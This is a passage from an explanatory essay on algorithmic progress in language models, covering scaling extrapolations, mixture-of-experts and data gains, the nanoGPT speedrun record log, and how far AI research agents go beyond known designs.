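| $10^{22}$ | 3.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3 |

The two rules work equally well at around $10^{19}$ FLOP, so comparing them at that size wouldn't reveal the mistake. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests the correction took two years partly because the error did little harm until models became very large, and partly because finding it required a series of expensive runs. The real saving is uncertain because we don't know which rule many companies were following.

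### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, as Ho notes, so a 2023 training budget is about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Over that distance, small errors in slope lead to very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. An earlier version of their work gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure, with a similar share for scale-dependent changes.

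The Transformer's measured advantage also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, which did better than two layers at every size they tested and improved faster with compute. But their largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters. Deeper LSTMs might do better at larger sizes, which would reduce the Transformer's advantage. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have done very little comparable work on LSTMs. On the other hand, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably understates the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

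An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs, but several studies found little difference in slope between architectures. The Transformer's advantage therefore plausibly grows with compute, but the figure of 352 is very uncertain.

### Do mixture-of-experts models also gain with scale?

An ordinary ("dense") Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without more calculation per token. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives a constant twofold efficiency gain. They did not study how the gain changes with scale, leaving that to future work.

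*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain that increases with compute. They trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, the formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter.

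They then trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them for each token, while the dense model has 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs.

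Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, also found that using a smaller share of the experts lowered the loss by a similar amount at every compute budget they tested. Since loss falls more slowly at large budgets, getting the same reduction by adding compute would take a larger multiple there. However, models that used a smaller share of their experts did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, so comparisons based on loss may overstate the practical benefit.

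The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mostly shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. The disagreement may also arise partly because Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, and many models since then have used more, smaller experts. Replacing their gain of 2 with 7 would raise the total gain from 3,360 to about 12,000 and make scale-dependent changes an even larger share of it.

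### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. The 2024 estimate couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more and generate some of it with other models.

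Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Losses are hard to compare across datasets, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer datasets improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and the newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

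As with Gundlach's components, the gains didn't multiply fully. Changing both the recipe and the dataset improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold.

Patel and Han think the main benefit of work on models was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison of small models misses almost all of this benefit, so they don't conclude that work on models mattered less. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and need much more text.

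Byrnes reaches a similar breakdown by a rougher method. He separates changes to the learning method from longer contexts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities that don't fit an efficiency measure. Apart from the Transformer, he attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to the learning method. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from hardware-specific tuning and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they are only an illustration, but those for methods and data are close to what Patel and Han later measured.

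Some gains from data depend on how people count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Ho concludes that both data and scale-dependent methods matter, but isn't sure they fully explain the measured progress. He thinks data better explains recent improvements that came without much growth in training compute.

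Data improvements can fit either explanation of faster research. Choosing better pages from existing text is a search among available designs, and researchers can test each filter on a small model. Text written by a strong model adds an option to the design space, because nobody could use it until such a model existed.

### Is a gain that grows with compute a larger design space?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to match a model trained with 2023's methods and budget. Even growing 4.1-fold a year, budgets would take nearly six years to increase that much. The newer methods therefore let a company in 2023 reach a loss that it could not have reached with an LSTM on the same budget.

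Researchers could already build Transformers in 2017. The invention enlarged the design space then, and its advantage over the LSTM grew afterwards because companies bought more compute. Larger budgets let them build larger Transformers, but the gap could widen without anyone inventing a new kind of model or getting better at choosing experiments. Counting that growth as a series of discoveries would attribute the effects of spending to research.

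The Kaplan correction, by contrast, required no new component. Researchers could have trained a smaller model on more text at any time, so the improvement came from choosing a better design among those already available. Its benefit also grows with compute, so a gain can depend on scale whether it comes from a new kind of design or a better choice among old ones. In the extrapolation to 2023, the new architecture accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain and the Kaplan correction for 16%, though these shares do not include the failed attempts behind each change.

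Scale dependence does make the search harder. A method that is slightly worse in small models but much better in large ones will fail a small test, and researchers may drop it. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Running more small tests doesn't help much when their results don't hold at larger scale, so researchers need larger experiments. Forethought's forecasts go further and treat some methods as available only with more compute.

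## Which kinds of change sped up a public training contest?

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants log each improvement separately, so anyone can see how much time each one saved. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, borrowed techniques and adjustments to the existing design account for about 70% of that fall, and clearly new methods for about 11%. In October 2026, one contestant reported a bigger cut than those from all the records since the start of 2025 combined.

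### The rules

In the contest described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), each entry trains a model on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss on unseen web text is 3.28 or lower. The shortest training time wins. The target is the loss that Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, reached in 45 minutes. Results vary between runs, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

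Contestants may change almost everything else, but not the text or the way it is split into tokens. In January 2025 one contestant split the text differently and finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record, but the run didn't count because it broke this rule. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves the rules of late 2024, which also limited the model to 124 million active parameters. That limit was gone by early 2025.

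### Adding up the savings

Savings multiply, so their logarithms can be added, and base 2 gives a convenient unit. A record that cuts the time from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{t_0}{t_1} \text{ halvings}$$

The contest's record training time fell from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes, which is about five halvings. This took 77 records, including the 45-minute baseline, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026).

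The clearest example of a new method is Muon, an optimiser that contestants introduced in October 2024. It cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a saving of 21% or 0.33 halvings. Another new method, Paired Head Attention, saved 3.1% in January 2026. A Transformer layer compares tokens in several "heads", and this method mixes the heads in pairs so that each comparison covers twice as many items.

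Some of the largest savings came from techniques developed outside the contest. One record saved 32% by combining several known techniques. These included ReLU², a function inside each layer that sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, and QK-norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares. FlexAttention, a tool for programming attention patterns efficiently, saved 30%. U-Net skip connections, which link early layers directly to late ones, came from a 2015 image network and saved 8%.

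Adjustments usually save less time. The model has a "softcap" that limits how extreme its scores for the next token can be, and lowering it from 30 to 15 saved 4.8%. Upgrading the PyTorch software library saved 8%. Fusing two operations, so that the GPU doesn't write the intermediate result to memory, typically saved 1 or 2%.

The table sorts the 76 improvements by their one-line descriptions in Jordan's log and, for later records, in the history in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). A record that combines several changes is listed under the category that most of them belong to. The U-Net record also doubled the learning rate, but it is listed under skip connections because Cunningham and Shetty credit those.

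| Group | Records | Halvings to January 2025 | Halvings from then to record 77 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | 3 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 11% |
| Imports | 10 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 1.77 | 35% |
| Adjustments | 52 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.77 | 35% |
| Unclear | 11 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 19% |
| All | 76 | 3.94 | 1.07 | 5.01 | 100% |

(Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The sums also leave out a change in the timing rules and software in 2025, which raised the standing record from 176 to 180.8 seconds.)

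On average, each new method or import saved about 12%, and each adjustment saved about 2%. Adjustments saved as much in total as imports only because there were five times as many of them.

More than half of the unclear total comes from the first improvement, which combined a tuned learning rate with rotary embeddings, a known way to encode word positions. For most of the others, the log doesn't show where the idea came from. One example is Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model stored information about each pair of neighbouring tokens and saved 5.3%. Even if every unclear record except the first were a new method, new methods would make up only 19% of the total.

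The boundaries between categories are also debatable. Cunningham and Shetty count library upgrades as imports. Using their classification would move about 4% of the total from adjustments to imports. More importantly, some adjustments exist only because of a new method. For example, one record listed in the table as an adjustment saved 14% by spreading Muon's extra calculations across the GPUs.

Labelling improvements by the part of the system they changed doesn't separate new ideas from old ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) labels three of the first nine improvements "architecture". These three account for 44% of the halvings in that period, but none of them was mainly a new method.

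Imports don't necessarily enlarge the design space either. Contestants could have added ReLU² or QK-norm on the first day, because other researchers had already found them. But FlexAttention and the paper behind some of the skip connections came out after the contest had begun. The new methods and the imports that came out after the start account for about a third of the classifiable savings. The rest came from choosing better among designs that contestants could already build.

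### Less text or faster code?

Training time is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. By early 2025, the winning recipe needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a nearly 14-fold reduction, and training time had fallen about 15-fold. Most of the speedup therefore came from training on less text, since the time per token had hardly changed. Faster code seems to have done little more than offset the extra computation that Muon and other additions required.

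Engineering mattered somewhat more later in the contest. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for a stretch of 2025, in which machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds and engineering changes saved about 9.

### Records credited to AI

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four are adjustments, and together they make up about 1% of the halvings. Hiverge's system improved how the GPUs share work, Locus fused two operations, and Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter texts.

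The fourth system, Aster, reorganised how the program reads memory and avoided some repeated calculations. *Aster* (2026) reports a saving of 1.6%, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after eight rounds of changes. By the time similar work appeared in the log, other contestants had cut the record to 92.1 seconds, and the work saved only 0.5%. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but Brunborg's history has no entry with that time.

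### How Muon works

Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in tables of numbers, or matrices, and each training step adds an update matrix $G$ to each one. Any matrix can be written as

$$G = U S V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain a set of independent directions, and $S$ gives the strength of the update in each. A few directions usually have most of the strength. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so the update becomes approximately $UV^\top$. This is called orthogonalising it. The usual explanation for why this helps is that rare but useful patterns produce weak signals, which an ordinary update nearly ignores.

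Calculating $U$, $S$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales $G$ so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeats a short calculation five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

The calculation keeps the directions the same and changes each strength $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. Over five repetitions, a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. Strengths of 0.1 and 1 end at 0.71 and 0.70, so strengths that differed by up to a factor of 100 become almost equal. The results aren't exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. The calculation uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, and adds less than 2% to the training time.

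Even Muon built on earlier work. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this type of calculation for a related optimiser, and Bernstein sent the contestants a draft of their paper. The contestants then worked out many of the details by experiment in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, where a test takes even less compute.

### Does Muon still help in larger models?

Muon was found through a test that took about half an hour on eight GPUs. Developers have since used it to train some of the largest open models, which are thousands of times larger than the one in the contest. Cunningham and Shetty list Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Trinity (400 billion). PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard optimiser.

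The use of Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 doesn't show how much it helps at that size, and smaller experiments suggest that the gain shrinks as models grow. Jordan estimated that models in the contest learned about 1.5 times as much from the same text with Muon. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of such optimisers over AdamW had shrunk to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. If the decline continued, little would be left in a very large model, though the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 presumably had their own evidence that Muon helped.

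Jordan also scaled up the recipe of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The result supports the recipe as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of Muon, which was only one of several changes.

Other records may not transfer at all. Jordan expects this of changes that impose extra structure on the network, such as the softcap, even though contestants borrowed the softcap from Google's much larger Gemma 2.

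### One record that changed the totals

The 14 records after record 77 cut the time from 86.1 to 67.6 seconds. The next record cut it by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. It combined a shallower network, less precise arithmetic, a new set of optimisers, a large table of short phrases and several other changes, so it can't be classified as one kind of change.

Brunborg then reported a time of 6.7 seconds in October 2026. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, and Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19 with hints, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 without them. Most of the overall gain comes from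 more common text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The hints account for 2.57 halvings, more than half the total from the first 76 improvements. If they count as a new method, the share of new methods in the whole history rises from 11% to at least 36%. Someone who sorted the log a month earlier would have reached quite a different conclusion about what drives progress.

It is less clear whether the hints enlarged the design space. Contestants could have built the design in 2024, since the processors were available from the start and tables of this kind are much older than neural language models. But contestants set more than 90 records without it, which suggests that they were unlikely to find it. If so, the design would count as added reach under the convention in the first section.

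We may also learn little from the record about training large models. A large model trains on far more text and retains more of it, so it would probably gain less from the table's hints. Much of the table also comes from text that the network never trains on, which arguably stretches the rule that every entry must use the same data.

### What the log leaves out

The log contains only successes, so we can't tell from it whether contestants became better at choosing what to try or just tried more. It would look the same whether they tried 760 changes to get the first 76 improvements, a hit rate of 1 in 10, or 76,000, a hit rate of 1 in 1,000. The company Prime Intellect has published about 10,000 run logs from AI agents working on an optimiser version of the contest, which should make it possible to estimate a hit rate for that version.

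The early records also make discovery look faster than it was, because the baseline used an old design. METR notes that progress in 2024 was mostly catching up with the frontier. But the baseline already included years of improvements since the original GPT-2. METR cites an estimate that training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly nine and a half halvings. Only about half of those halvings happened in the contest's first 77 records.

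The list of records also leaves out designs that learn well but run slowly. BlinkDL trained RWKV-7, an architecture that keeps a running memory as an LSTM does, to the target loss in 3,200 steps. The record-holding Transformer of the time took 3,242 steps, with the same amount of text per step. But RWKV-7's code was inefficient, so the run was too slow to set a record.

A new capability, such as reaching a loss of 2.5, also doesn't count in the log unless the same change gets the model to a loss of 3.28 sooner.

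## Do AI research agents search faster or reach further?

In machine learning, AI research agents have so far mostly searched known kinds of design faster. These agents propose changes, write the code and run the experiments with little human help. Nearly all their designs tune or recombine parts that people had already published. AI has gone more clearly beyond known methods in mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can check each answer reliably and with little computation.

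### How different are agents' designs from human ones?

The most direct measurement comes from *When AI Designs AI*, which puts human and AI designs on the same map. It collects 327 human methods for six tasks: identifying birds in photographs, labelling emotions in text, classifying the members of a network, predicting missing links in another network, and two kinds of forecasting.

Language models then broke the methods for each task into modules, and human experts corrected the result. A module is a job that a method has to do, such as combining the predictions of several models, and it comes with a list of the ways people have done it. A design $a$ becomes a list of choices, where $x_v(a)$ is the choice for module $v$. Its distance from human work is the number of modules in which it differs from the closest human method $h$:

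$$d(a) = \min_{h}\; \big|\{v : x_v(a) \neq x_v(h)\}\big|$$

If a design copies a human method but replaces one module with another option, its distance is at most 1. If it changes only the learning rate, its distance is 0, because the map does not include settings.

Six agents attempted each task twice, once with the human papers and code supplied and once without, for a total of 72 runs. Ten runs matched or beat the best human result, and eight of them were on the emotion task. On one of the forecasting tasks, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

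| Distance from the nearest human method | Share of agents' designs |
|---|---|
| Same choice in every module | 45.3% |
| One module different | 28.4% |
| Two or more modules different | about 23% |
| Outside the map | 3.2% |

The researchers counted 96.8% of the designs as inside the human space, but they defined that space broadly. If an agent made a choice that no human method had used, they added it to the module's list and still counted the design as inside. Only a design that the modules couldn't describe counted as outside. By the stricter measure, 4.7% of the individual choices were new.

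The study also has no useful human baseline. The researchers built the map from human methods, so all of those methods fall inside it by construction. A fairer test would build the map from older papers and count how many newer human papers fall outside it. Many human papers probably change only a module or two as well.

Moving further from human work didn't help the agents much. None of the 23 designs outside the map ranked in the top quarter for its task. If these designs were as good as the rest, the chance of that would be $0.75^{23}$, or about 1 in 750, although designs from the same run aren't independent. MLEvolve moved furthest from human work, with 57.2% of its designs differing from every human method in three or more modules, and it came last overall.

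New choices did have some use, though. They made up 12% of the choices in the best designs from the ten successful runs, compared with 4.7% in all designs inside the map. Eight of the ten runs were on one task, so the difference may reflect that task more than the value of novelty. All ten runs also combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain accuracy.

Most of the successful runs seem to have found a better method by recombining known parts, rather than by tuning a design or expanding the space, the other two routes described in the first section. In eight of the ten, the winning method differed from a human one by at most two modules, and none produced a winner outside the map.

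The conditions favoured safe choices. Each run had 24 hours on a single V100, a GPU from 2017, and could submit at most ten solutions. If a new kind of design works in one attempt in 50, an agent has only an 18% chance of getting it to work in ten attempts. The agents also used models that their developers have since replaced, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Even so, the agents didn't use all the freedom they had. In a typical run, an agent tried only three or four distinct designs. Agents searched for existing methods for their task in only two of the 60 runs with internet access, and they opened just 5.4% of the papers and code supplied to them. They seem to have relied on what the models had learned in training.

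### How many attempts do agents need?

Longer searches give agents more chances to find something unusual. Karpathy's autoresearch and *Auto-Research Arena* both worked on small language models. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design layers for language models and rules for reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites many kinds of program, from mathematical procedures to scheduling rules.

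| Search | Attempts | Successes | Hit rate | Parts in the successful designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, first round | about 700 | 20 improvements | 1 in 35 | Known |
| Auto-Research Arena, final search | 305 valid candidates | 203 beat a fixed reference | 2 in 3 | Mostly close to published ones |
| ASI-Evolve, layers | 1,350 candidates | 105 beat a human design | 1 in 13 | Mostly known, newly arranged |
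| ASI-Evolve, training rules | 300 rounds | 10 beat the standard rule on a small model | 1 in 30 | Known techniques in new formulas |
| AlphaEvolve | no public total | no public total | unknown | Known operations in new procedures |

Autoresearch mostly did tuning. Cunningham and Shetty list the changes behind its 11% speedup, including adjustments to AdamW optimiser constants, a multiplier for QK-norm, and even a new random seed, which can help only by luck. Karpathy described the improvements as real but not yet novel research.

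In the second round, the agent did add new parts to the architecture, including an extra skip connection, along with more tuning. Together the changes cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Karpathy explained in a Hacker News comment that the agent had instructions to draw ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun contest. The parts were new to his program, but the agent probably took them from the contest, where people had already tested them.

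ASI-Evolve began with much more human knowledge, in the form of notes on 100 papers. Its task was to design attention layers whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not with its square. In each round the system chose some earlier designs, looked up related notes, wrote a new design, tested it in a small model and recorded an analysis for later rounds. Xu and colleagues traced where the designs came from, and their figures imply a hit rate for each source:

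| Source of the design | Share of all designs | Share of the 105 winners | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7% | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% | 6.9% |
| New | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% |

New designs did worse, but they had only about seven successes in 179 attempts, so the difference could be chance. Few winners were new mainly because the system rarely tried anything new.

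The best design sends information along short-range and long-range paths, each controlled by its own gate. Gates and paths of this kind are familiar, but their arrangement is new. With 1.3 billion parameters, the design averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. That is nearly three times the improvement from Mamba2, another human design. However, the lead was 1.52 points on tests used to guide the search and only 0.25 on six other tests. Some of the gain probably came from choosing the best of many candidates on the tests that guided the search.

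Similarly, the search for training rules found ten that beat the standard one on a small model, but only three of them gave significant improvements in every area tested on a larger model.

The human notes mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. Xu and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of packing 26 circles into a square. Without notes, the search improved slowly until it had built up enough experience of its own to reach a productive pace. The rule for choosing which earlier design to build on also mattered. With the same language model, the search took 17 rounds to reach a near-record packing under one rule and 79 under another.

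In *Auto-Research Arena*, the overall hit rate was two in three, but it rose during the search. None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but all 25 in the last round did. The search started with a library of ideas from earlier searches. The main experiments behind that work took more than 9,000 attempts, which are not included in the figure of 305.

The earlier searches produced 32 distinct findings. The nine that the researchers describe in detail all resemble published techniques, with some differences. For example, one agent saved parameters by replacing eight Transformer blocks with a single block that runs eight times. It gave each pass its own learned strength, whereas related human work had set the strength by the number of passes. It is hard to tell whether the agent worked this out or adapted something it had read, because its model had trained on so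 much of the literature.

AlphaEvolve needs a starting program and a way to score new versions. Language models rewrite the program while the system keeps a varied collection of good versions to build on (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, *Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025). Besides the training speedup mentioned earlier, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

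It also improved on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices for the first time in 56 years. Such methods consist of additions and multiplications, so none of the parts were new. But people had searched for a better method for decades without success, so this counts as added reach under the first section's convention. Recombining known parts can extend reach when there are enough possible combinations.

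### When does it help to write new code?

An agent that can edit a whole program has a far larger design space than one that can only change its settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured how much this freedom helped on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 settings from the training program, gave each method 24 hours of training time, and repeated this three times.

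| Method | What it could change | Best loss (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5 language model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a model-based search program | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of Opus 4.6 and a search program | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Opus 4.6 could rewrite anything, but it did no better than a much older kind of program that adjusted 14 values. The larger design space didn't help because the agent found nothing in it that beat good tuning. Some of the language models also learned poorly from their own failures. One language-model method ran out of memory in 48% of its attempts, almost as often as random search, while TPE did so in 11%.

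In the hybrid, an evolutionary search program proposed each combination of settings. On 30% of attempts, the program passed its current estimates to the language model, which could propose a different combination. The language model contributed knowledge about training, and the search program kept track of the results. The best result therefore came from choosing combinations better within the smaller space.

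*Auto-Research Arena* found nearly the opposite on the same starting program. The task was to find a model that used fewer resources while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. TPE again adjusted settings, while an agent using Claude Opus 5 changed the code one step at a time. Each had about 100 experiments per target.

| Target | Starting program | TPE | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
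| Computation per token (million FLOP) | 239 | 100 | 57 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Training time to reach the limit (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |

TPE came last of the seven methods in this group. Many of the savings required changes to the structure, such as reusing one block at several depths, which can't be made by adjusting existing settings. The agent also used a newer model, so the two comparisons differ in more than the target. Still, the pattern makes sense because people had already worked hard to lower the loss of such programs, which left little to find except better settings. They had put less effort into making this program tiny, so the agent's ability to write new parts was more useful there.

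Not all of the gains lasted in longer training runs. Each candidate trained for ten minutes during the searches, and the researchers later retrained six of the winners for an hour. One outperformed the starting program until about minute 51, then fell behind because its learning rate had dropped too early for a longer run.

Agents don't always use the freedom to change an algorithm. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then ran the resulting code from scratch for up to 12 hours. On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

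Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like settings and training length, averaging 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as by altering the loss or the update rule, and averaged 0.226. When agents spent more effort on reasoning, the share that made these deeper changes rose from 8% to 64%.

This doesn't prove that deeper changes cause better scores, since agents that think longer may do everything better. An agent that changes the learning rule may also just be switching to a well-known one. Of all 290 attempts, 124 left the project worse than before. Still, more reasoning raised the low share of deep changes by a lot, so that share isn't a fixed limit on what agents can do.

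Better judgement can also lead an agent to try a design it would otherwise have neglected. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) used one model to choose what to try and another to code it. The first model reads the logs of earlier experiments to work out whether an idea was bad or just badly implemented. Across 22 tasks, this approach raised the average score by 15.3% over leading search methods.

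On a maze task, the older methods had proposed a network with memory but dropped it after unstable early runs. A version of the new system that also trained on its own search history kept returning to the idea and made it work. The memory design was already the best known human solution, so this success came more from continuing to work on a known idea than from inventing a new one.

### How much of the research do agents speed up?

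An agent can speed up only the stages of research that it takes over. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students who work on computer systems, such as networks and databases. A search like AlphaEvolve's automates designing algorithms, which took 21.5% of the students' time, and evaluating them, which took 20.1%. If both became instant, the students would finish projects only about 1.7 times as fast, because they would still have to choose the problem, build the tests and write up the results.

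Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, concludes that AI can search more configurations of learning algorithms than people can by hand. That would be a gain in throughput, and it could be true even if every configuration used familiar parts.

Much of what agents find is skilful use of known techniques. According to Cunningham and Shetty, several benchmarks report that agents speed up programs without discovering new algorithms. One 142-fold speedup came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematics library. In January 2026 the AI system TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of a GPU program by more than 15%. The program is used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The engineers who set the task found TTT-Discover's strategy similar to the best human ones, but better executed.

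When work on ideas speeds up, testing can also become the slowest step. Xu and colleagues needed hours of GPU time to test one layer design, so their system checked each design for broken rules and filtered out duplicates before training began. Researchers also have to decide how long each test should last. With 20 GPU-hours, one search in *Auto-Research Arena* could test 60 designs for 20 minutes each or 12 designs for 100 minutes each. The 20-minute tests led to a model with about 123,000 parameters that barely met a loose limit on the loss, while the 100-minute tests led to one with 7.9 million parameters and a much lower loss.

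### Why are proofs different?

A computer can prove that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices is correct by multiplying out the method's formulas and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. If they agree, the method works for every pair of matrices of the size it was designed for. Counting its multiplications then shows whether it uses fewer than the old method.

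Xu and colleagues also point to FunSearch, an earlier AI system. It found procedures that did better than human-designed ones on combinatorial problems, where the goal is to find the best of a huge number of arrangements.

These results are evidence against the view that AI can only repeat known methods. They don't show that agents will also find new methods for designing large models, because the feedback is very different. Multiplying out formulas is quick and gives the same answer every time, whereas a training run may take weeks and its result varies from run to run. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one.

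Software for running computer systems lies between the two. Cheng and colleagues argue that AI suits this field because researchers can cheaply measure how well a new scheduling or routing rule performs in a simulator. In one case study, AI found a method for spreading a mixture-of-experts model's work across GPUs. This method ran five times faster than the best one previously known. Each case study took a few hours and cost at most several tens of dollars.

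Whether a group can reach a design can depend on how much it costs to check each idea. Suppose one idea in 100,000 works and a group has $1 million. If a check costs $1, the group can test a million ideas and will almost certainly find a good one. If a check needs a $10,000 training run, the group can test only 100 ideas and has a 0.1% chance of success. The same AI, with ideas of the same quality, would seem inventive or unoriginal depending on the cost of a check.

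Small training runs are cheaper but can give misleading results. If a small test wrongly passes 1% of bad ideas, a million ideas will produce about 10,000 false successes along with the ten real ones. Checking all of them with $10,000 runs would cost about $100 million.

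## What does each explanation predict about future progress?

If AI agents only get faster at finding improvements they could already find, each advance should bring a short burst of progress. Progress can keep speeding up only if new agents also find improvements that older ones never would. Economists disagree about how likely that is, partly because nobody has good data on how much research depends on large, expensive experiments.

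### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an algorithm to an apple tree, where each apple is an improvement that nobody has found yet. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\underbrace{\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A}}_{\text{low apples left}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}}_{\text{high apples left}}$$

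Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples that agents can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to those in earlier sections.)

If agents work alone, $x_H$ is zero and the share left is $\lambda e^{-r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)$. After one unit of spending, three different agents would leave:

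| Agent | Rate | Reach | Improvements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.6 | 40.4% |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 0.6 | 40.0% |
| Longer reach | 5 | 0.8 | 20.5% |

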